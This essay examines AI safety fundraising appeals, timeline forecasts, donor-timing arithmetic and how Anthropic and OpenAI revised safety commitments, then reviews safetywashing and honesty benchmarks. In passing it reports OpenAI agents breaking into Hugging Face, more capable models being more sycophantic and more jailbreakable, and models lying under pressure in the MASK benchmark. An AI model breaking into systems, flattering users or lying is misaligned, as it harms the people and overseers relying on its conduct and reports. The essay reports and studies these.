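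### Three claims in one appeal

Urgent appeals for AI safety funding usually combine three claims: that the danger is near, that the work will reduce it, and that money now is worth much more than money later. Any of these can be true without the others. An astronomer could be right that a comet will hit Earth next year but be raising money for a telescope that would not reduce the danger. A group could also be doing useful work on a danger that is 30 years away, in which case its donors might do better to wait.

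In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, made a fairly calm appeal in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He wrote that the field had grown rapidly since ChatGPT but that funding had not kept pace. More than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures gave it through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Todd mainly argued that other donors could now fill these gaps. One reader commented that the appeal had persuaded them to sell an extra $200,000 of OpenAI shares to "donate rapidly."

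By November 2026 the appeals were much more urgent. On November 13 Nikola Jurkovic, who has led workshops on planning for short timelines, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) argued that avoiding catastrophe might well require AI companies to slow down sharply or pause within 6 to 12 months, and urged people in the field to work toward that. He was asking mainly for people's time, but the same argument supports urgent requests for money.

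In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (November 25, 2026), Vael Gates wrote that the window for slowing AI was probably short, that grassroots groups were badly underfunded for what they could achieve, and that more money would be useful "in terms of weeks, not months." Gates also noted that the groups had written most of their own descriptions, that nobody had independently verified them, and that Gates had founded one such group, Humans in Control. Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, lists Gates as raising money for that group's student program. Donors should know about this interest, though it doesn't make the appeal wrong.

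People in this field were predicting dates for advanced AI long before the current boom. The Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found in 2000, originally planned to build a superhuman AI. In its early years, it said on its website that its AI would probably surpass human abilities around 2008 or 2010, with a full range of 2005 to 2020, and that the date depended heavily on funding. The institute never built such a system. It came to see advanced AI as a grave danger, turned to alignment research, and later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

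The early forecast was an overpromise of the same kind as the medical ones, because the institute was predicting what it would deliver and had little evidence that a small nonprofit could. People who warn about AI today are mostly predicting what large companies will do, and they can point to years of measured progress.

### Has AI advanced faster than people expected?

The best recent check on the first claim is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. Developments they expected in six months generally took 6 to 18 months.

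The forecasting errors were largest in mathematics. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent in September 2026. The median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He has argued since early 2025 that AI might advance very quickly, so he is not a neutral judge, but he reports his own errors as well as other people's.

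At first, AI progressed somewhat more slowly than the people who gave the most urgent warnings had predicted. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the things they could measure ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

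In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was speeding up the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this speedup was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario. Its authors now think AI will probably become good enough during 2027 that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human ones. They wrote that, if so, it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development.

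They also admitted that the speedup had surprised them. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4 percent, even in the most aggressive version of their model. The error supports their general warning that AI could move fast, but it is also a reason to doubt the precise dates such models produce.

Jurkovic's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2024, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* gave a median forecast of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In February 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2029, saying his predictions for 2025 had been "a bit too bullish." After METR's report he moved it back to about the end of 2027, according to a note on a later version of the post. He gave his reasons each time, as an honest forecaster should. But donors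 who followed his forecasts would have extended their planning by about two years in February, then had to shorten it by the same amount by November.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, but also devotes a section to the many skeptics of such early dates.

### Why a good forecast says little about a grant

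Todd's scores cover what AI can do and how much money it earns. They are evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but not direct evidence that it is about to become dangerous. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Incidents are better evidence of danger than test scores. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

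Even if the danger were proven to be near, a donor still wouldn't know which group to fund. Suppose one group trains experts to inspect AI companies and another runs a website with a contact form. Both can cite the same forecast, so it gives the donor no reason to prefer one over the other. Supporters of the Human Genome Project benefited from a similar confusion when their good record on sequencing made their medical predictions more believable.

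Short timelines can also weaken the case for a grant. Jurkovic thinks most people doing nontechnical AI safety work are following plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a charity that cites his forecast to raise money for a three-year program is also giving donors a reason not to fund it.

Jurkovic recommends persuading AI companies to slow down voluntarily, lobbying California for a law or executive order, and lobbying the federal government if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in occurs. For technical researchers, he favors measuring how fast AI is progressing and investigating incidents, both of which governments and companies would need to do to enforce a pause. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to see whether a company or California has acted on these proposals. It will be harder to tell how much credit the advocates deserve,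 for the same reason that nobody can say how much the Cancer Moonshot contributed to a falling death rate.

### What funded groups have delivered

Nobody seems to have systematically compared what AI safety groups told donors they would do with what they did. One informal survey of the field, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, describes groups whose websites explain the problem's importance, call for action and provide contact details, "and then nothing." It notes that one of these groups may be working quietly. Another group had nine employees and launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025, but the survey could not establish what donors were getting for their money.

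Some appeals describe what the money buys rather than what it achieves. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* asks donors to keep supporting the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to independent researchers and people changing careers. It estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work. Donors can check this figure, and it is more honest than a promise to save the world. But a program can meet such a target without helping anyone, as with the 100,000 Genomes Project's count of genomes.

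Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is a more encouraging case. It runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood was one of two outside organizations OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Few organizations could have done this work, so the grant probably helped create a useful capability, though this doesn't show that the investigation made AI safer.

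Groups that believe time is short could easily provide better evidence. Before asking for money, they could name something they will finish within six months, then report whether they did. An early milestone makes exaggeration riskier in any grant, and a fundraiser who says that only the next year matters has little reason to refuse one.

### Is money now worth more than money later?

Suppose a donor can give a dollar today or invest it and give the proceeds in a year. Let *p* be the chance that the window for useful work closes within the year, and assume that investments grow by 10 percent and that money given after the window closes achieves nothing. If a dollar given today is worth 1, waiting is worth:

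(1 − *p*) × 1.1

If *p* is 0.3, waiting is worth 0.77 times as much as giving now, so the donor should give now. If *p* is 0.05, waiting is worth 1.045 times as much, so it is slightly better. The two options are equal when *p* is about 0.09.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares might expect it to grow by 50 percent rather than 10. But if other donors are about to fund the best projects, a dollar given next year might do 20 percent less good. The table shows the value of waiting in each case.

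| Chance that the window closes within a year | 10% growth | 50% growth | 10% growth, and next year's gifts do 20% less good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.045 | 1.43 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| Give now if the chance is above | 9% | 33% | Always give now |

The middle column makes waiting look better than it probably is. AI shares are most likely to rise sharply if AI advances quickly, which is also when the window is most likely to close. A donor who expects 50 percent growth therefore has reason to doubt that *p* is only 5 percent.

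In *AI Risk timelines* (January 2026), Colbourn argued that people should plan around the year by which AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, rather than the usual 50 percent, because the whole world is at stake. He thought that year was 2026, and he wanted a global treaty to ban superintelligent AI. At 10 percent, the formula puts the value of waiting at 0.99, so a donor would barely need to hurry. Enormous stakes are a reason to give generously, but they raise the value of a gift today and a gift next year by the same proportion, so they don't favor giving sooner unless the window is also likely to close.

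The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues imply a much higher chance. If the window closes when AI takes over AI research, *p* could easily be 50 percent or more, which would make waiting worth at most 0.55. Someone who thinks the chance is 2 percent would value waiting at 1.08, and so would wait. Most of the disagreement about when to give therefore comes from disagreement about the first claim.

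The same formula helps in judging Gates's "weeks, not months." A 30 percent chance that the window closes within a year is about 3 percent a month if the risk is spread evenly. Allowing for investment growth, a donor who waited a month would lose about 2 percent of the value of the gift. That is a small loss in exchange for finding out whether a group is any good. The loss could be far larger if the group was about to lay off its staff or a legislature was about to vote, but the group can tell donors so. Short timelines therefore rarely justify giving without checking, though they are a good reason not to wait years.

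Donors also hear that their gifts will attract other money. Coefficient Giving explains that many of its main grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. It has occasionally offered formal matches too. A match makes a gift more valuable, but it is a reason to give now only if the offer will expire.

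### The expected wave of AI wealth

AI safety has never had as much money as medical research, but it may soon have much more than before. According to Fortune (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the groups that warn of AI catastrophe, found that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Moskovitz was by far the largest donor. The others included Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

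In September 2026 Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated that AI wealth would soon add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan reports that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) reports that Anthropic has since done so. The $40 billion would go to every kind of cause. If 5 percent went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice the total that Weiss-Blatt had counted over many years.

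The prospect of new money strengthens the case for giving now, because a donor who waits will compete with much richer ones to fund the best projects. It also makes it harder to claim that the field will remain short of money. The most convincing request is for bridge funding to keep good groups going until the new money arrives. Gates makes a related point, that moving money and turning it into results both take time.

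The main shortage may be people to assess proposals rather than money, though. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post debated in May 2026, argued that the field lacked such people. One participant in the debate could not see how a large funder could be "begging for more grantmakers" while another funder existed and so many organizations still needed money. If assessment is the bottleneck, a gift to a big fund may go unspent for months, and a donor who can judge a group directly has more to offer.

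The new wealth could also disappear. Chen asked several people how likely it was that Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies would lose around 80 percent of their value within two years. One cited an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's AI, Claude, and guessed that the true chance was higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. Another reply was that a crash might matter less than it seems, since AI would probably advance more slowly afterward and safety funding would be less urgent. Donors who fear a crash can sell their shares now and decide later where to give.

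### The charge that alarm is a fundraising device

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI at the time, claimed that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) later accused the same network of a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown.

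Sacks was right that the money comes from very few people, and Todd said much the same in his appeal. Wang's charge of coordination is less damaging than it sounds, because any serious lobbying campaign coordinates its work, and advocates such as Jurkovic openly publish their plans for a slowdown.

Little evidence supports the claim that the distrust was manufactured. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), donors spent most of the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and safety groups have only recently turned to social media. Videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that warns about superintelligence, had just over 8,000 views in total during 2025 and early 2026. Paid work with popular creators did much better, with two videos getting 1.6 million and 1.8 million views. But a few popular videos could hardly explain distrust across a whole country, and many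 people dislike AI for other reasons, such as data centers near their homes.

Government officials renewed the attack in September 2026, this time on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many AI safety donors. The attack does not seem to have worked. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that opposition to AI appears to have grown since then, and cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) responds that critics were judging the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, including some who work on AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone.

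Other critics think the alarm serves the AI industry. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026) accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and gain influence over regulation. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) takes the danger seriously but argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies to oppose them. These criticisms are hard to reconcile with Sacks's, but they point to a real conflict of interest, since much of the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies will come from people who own shares in them. Those shares also make it unlikely that the donors are spreading alarm for profit, because many would lose money if AI slowed down.

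Both sides also raise money by warning about each other. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and donors spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle. Several donors said they gave mainly because they feared industry money would silence candidates. They had some reason to worry, because Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. By October, the group was reporting no new donations for the latest quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

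A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. A warning, like a promise, should be judged by whether it went beyond the evidence available at the time. The recent warnings that AI would advance quickly mostly did not. Gates's suggestion that grassroots advocacy may be the field's most underfunded area is harder to accept, because nobody has compared the results of such advocacy with those of the alternatives.

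### How a warning differs from a promise

When Francis Collins said that gene-based drugs would arrive by 2020, he was forecasting the results of research that he and his colleagues were asking the public to fund. When Jurkovic says that superintelligence may arrive by 2028, he is forecasting what AI companies will do, so no AI safety group will have kept or broken a promise, whether he is right or wrong. Only the second claim in an appeal, that the work will reduce the danger, is a promise to deliver something, and it has the least evidence behind it.

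A failed warning is harder to judge than a failed promise. Everyone can see when a promised cure hasn't arrived, but when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the people who predicted it may have been wrong or may have helped prevent it. Suppose California forces AI companies to slow down in 2027 and nothing terrible happens by 2030. Supporters will credit the law, critics will say there was never any danger, and the outcome will be consistent with both explanations.

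The incentives are still similar. A medical researcher may win a grant by offering more hope than a rival, much as an AI safety group may win a donation by sounding more alarmed than another group. Daniel Koshland used both hope and moral pressure in his editorial supporting the genome project. AI companies also make promises about their own safety work, such as the computing power OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment team. These promises are more like the genome project's technical goals, because the companies decide whether to keep them.

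## Whether urgency has licensed drift in AI safety work

AI companies have broken or withdrawn some of the promises that won them support as careful developers. Anthropic says competition and rapid AI progress forced its changes. That may be true, but the same argument could justify almost anything the company wanted to do. OpenAI's best-known broken promise had more to do with the vagueness of the pledge than with urgency. Under the test applied earlier to genomics, a promise licenses drift only if the work departed from its mission, a broad claim was used to justify the departure, and a modest claim would have prevented or exposed it.

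### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would try to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led it. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Compute is the processing power AI researchers need for their experiments.

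The team published its main result that December, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. People may someday have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. To imitate this, the researchers trained GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, including its mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It did much better than the weaker model, but worse than it would have if trained on correct answers. This was useful early work, and OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for outside research on the problem.

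In May 2024 both leaders left, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days, ten months into its four-year project. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

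Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do." Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then defended the company's safety record at greater length. OpenAI said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups. In their public replies, Altman and Brockman did not say how much compute the team had received.

A shortfall would have been hard to prove anyway. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, points out that OpenAI had not defined how it would measure compute or how anyone could verify the amount. Some readers took the pledge to mean a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would have for four years, rather than a fifth of what it had in July 2023. If the company had 100 units of computing capacity that month and doubled it every year, it would have 800 by July 2026, and a team with a fixed 20 units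 would be getting 2.5 percent.

OpenAI's case is mainly a broken technical promise and only a weak example of urgency licensing drift. The company continued to do safety research but moved away from what it had promised, and urgency did not make this easier to defend. It had warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade, so closing the team after ten months looked worse than it otherwise would have. OpenAI benefited more from the vague unit in its promise. If it had promised a specific number of chips and reported the figure every quarter, outsiders could have noticed a shortfall before the team's leaders resigned.

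### Anthropic's case for building what it warns about

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Anthropic now builds some of the world's most capable AI while warning that such AI could be catastrophic.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that because many companies and countries can build powerful AI, the danger depends largely on how they build it (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a careful company can invent safety methods that others adopt and show that caution is compatible with commercial success. He calls this a "Race to the Top." He says that when new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned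 down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Some evidence besides Amodei's own account supports this. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. But governments were also pressing companies to adopt frameworks, and adopting one does not prove that a company has become safer. Amodei has also said, in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months.

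Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but it also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks it works less well.

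The two sides disagree about whether the benefit of Anthropic competing outweighs the harm of making everyone hurry. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defended Anthropic by supposing that things have about an 80 percent chance of going well if it builds the most powerful AI, and 60 percent if a rival does. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose Anthropic also has a 40 percent chance of getting there first. Competing then raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to 68 percent. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and this lowers the chance by ten percentage points whoever wins, the overall chance falls to 58 percent and Anthropic should have stayed out. In this example, competing is worthwhile only if the hurry lowers the chance by less than eight points.

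Anthropic's position has shifted. In March 2023 it said it did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. Three and a half years later, Amodei described the advantages of being in the lead.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a promise to stop training more powerful AI if the company could not make it adequately safe. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted by Futurism.

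Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow some of those recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments," and grades its own progress.

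Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected the promise to become harmful, though it acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen." In an April update, the company stated explicitly that it remains free to pause (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it made the promise in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky points out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had specifically warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast." As with the hedged medical claims of 2000, many people heard a stronger promise than the company had made. Anthropic benefited from that impression, so it should have done more to correct it.

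GovAI concluded that, on balance, a company should admit its limits rather than keep a commitment it would not follow. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the head of Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

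### The break with former allies

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion when trading closed that day and that its value has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful successors on their own. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September over safety.

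The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and a broad coalition had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public." They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company."

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon is a prominent advocate of building AI faster. Both complain about Anthropic's image, which suggests that the complaint does not depend on one view of AI's danger. But Verdon and several other critics run technology companies, some of which may gain if customers trust Anthropic less.

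Some of the statement's charges are stronger than others. Amodei more or less concedes that Anthropic's lead speeds up the field. The claim that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" is an unfair description of the February change, which the company announced and defended in the press. The statement also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for self-serving regulation, but gives no examples.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and people at the center of its work. Amodei gave a fuller defense in his essay, published 12 days later, writing that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The company has also begun working with outside evaluators, after promising them roughly the access an employee would have. If these evaluators can publish their findings, those findings will be better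 evidence than anything Anthropic writes about itself.

### The six-week delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run it. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

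The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland explains that Anthropic is continuing the rest of its research, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to make future models more capable. Lifland expects more from this promise, estimating that if Anthropic kept it while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the 14-day wait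 would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the model from Lifland's group, so their estimate doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. The criticism is fair if Anthropic's six-week delay is meant to postpone superintelligence. But Amodei said the delay was mainly for improving security and alignment, so it should also be judged by what Anthropic fixes in that time.

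Outsiders cannot yet judge this. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is plausible, but Anthropic could settle the matter by letting its outside evaluators report how it used its computers during those weeks.

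### Justification or excuse?

Anthropic's defenders can argue that urgency justifies its changes. If rivals will build superintelligence soon whatever Anthropic does, a decision to stop on its own would remove a careful company and leave the danger in place. A company that realizes this should say so and withdraw the promise, because people might otherwise rely on it. Anthropic has also made some sacrifices for safety, including the delay.

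Anthropic's critics can argue that urgency has become an excuse. The belief that someone else would be worse would allow Anthropic to continue at almost any level of danger, and every other company could say the same. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not name the evidence that would convince him. Anthropic also profits from continuing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

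The three conditions give a mixed result. Anthropic always planned to build advanced AI, so building it is not drift. But the company was at first reluctant to speed up the field and later began defending its choice to lead it, and that change probably is drift, at least in part. The second condition clearly holds, because a company can defend nearly any decision if its mission is to make the world safer than it would otherwise have been.

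The third condition is harder to assess. A specific claim like the 2023 promise should limit drift, and it did make the change obvious. But it did not prevent the change, because Anthropic could rewrite the promise by itself without penalty. This is stronger evidence that urgency licensed drift than the case of California's stem cell agency, though it is not proof. If Anthropic's rivals would have raced ahead regardless, the change may still have been right.

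### Safety research that mostly measures ability

Drift can also occur within research. Scientists may use the label "safety research" for work that makes AI more capable, a practice Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing" in their paper *Safetywashing*. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later signed the statement against Anthropic.

They wanted to know whether popular safety tests measured anything beyond general ability. For their main analysis, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They used principal component analysis to find the single scale that captured the most variation in these scores, about 71 percent. Each model's position on that scale was its capability score. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on each safety test.

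Ren and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. It is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank in the same order on both scales except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 90 percent. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that higher always meant safer.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
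|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
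| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. A company could improve its scores on these just by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety. The negative correlations are more worrying because they mean more capable models tended to be more sycophantic and to contain more information that could help someone make a weapon.

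A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because an AI that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. But a donor may be funding work that companies would have done anyway. Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers have an incentive to describe their work as safety research when they apply for grants, though they did not examine any applications or estimate how often this happens. The models they tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

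Several of the same researchers tried to solve one of these problems in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty from accuracy. They ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief, so a false answer given out of ignorance is inaccurate but not dishonest. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a better honesty score is less likely to be a side effect of making a model more capable.

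Safety research meets the second condition for licensing drift, because "safety" is broad enough to cover much ordinary AI research. It would probably meet the third, since funders could expose the problem by asking applicants how closely their measure of success correlates with capability. But nobody has shown how much safety funding has gone to such work, so the first condition is unproven.

### Where the comparison with the genome fails

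The Human Genome Project depended on Congress for money every year and gave its data away. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from customers, who mostly pay for what AI can do, and can raise more from investors. A company can therefore keep growing even if it loses the trust of people who supported it for its safety work. Celera is a closer comparison, since it sold genetic data and warned investors about its business. Anthropic went further and warned its investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to Nolan.

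AI safety also has no agreed end product. Geneticists could define a finished sequence precisely, but nobody has a similar definition of a safe superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold, or which protections will then be enough. Without an agreed goal, it is difficult to say what would count as drift.

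The most important difference is that drift itself could be dangerous. If a genomics institute moves from curing diabetes to building databases, taxpayers lose money and patients wait longer, but an AI company that moves from preventing a catastrophe to competing for the lead may help cause it. People who support such a company should therefore ask for evidence earlier than they would from a medical program, before drift becomes obvious.

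### A commitment that people could check

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its published safety goals. It had launched several ambitious security projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. These goals were specific, but Anthropic judged its own success, and launching a project is not the same as making anything more secure. A stronger commitment would name the result, the date, the judge and the consequence of missing it. For example, an AI company could promise the following:

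| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Result | Hired attackers with the access of an ordinary employee spend 30 days trying to copy the weights of the company's most capable model, and fail |
| Date | June 30, 2027 |
| Judge | An outside evaluator, named in advance, that the company cannot dismiss and that publishes its verdict |
| Consequence | If the attackers succeed, or the test has not taken place by the deadline, the company forfeits $500 million that it has already placed with a third party |

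The forfeited money could go to independent safety research. A fine avoids Anthropic's main objection to promising a pause, because the company would not have to stop while its rivals continued. But the fine has to be large enough to deter a company from skipping security. Suppose proper security costs $200 million and a company that skips it is certain to fail the test. It would save $200 million and forfeit $500 million, so it should pay for the security. If the attackers would find the weakness only one time in three, the expected loss is about $167 million, and the company would save money by taking the risk. The evaluator would then need better attackers, or the company would have to put up more than $600 million.

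Passing would show only that one team could not steal the weights, not that the AI was safe. A small nonprofit could make the same kind of promise with much less money by agreeing to return part of a grant if an outside reviewer finds that the nonprofit missed an early milestone.
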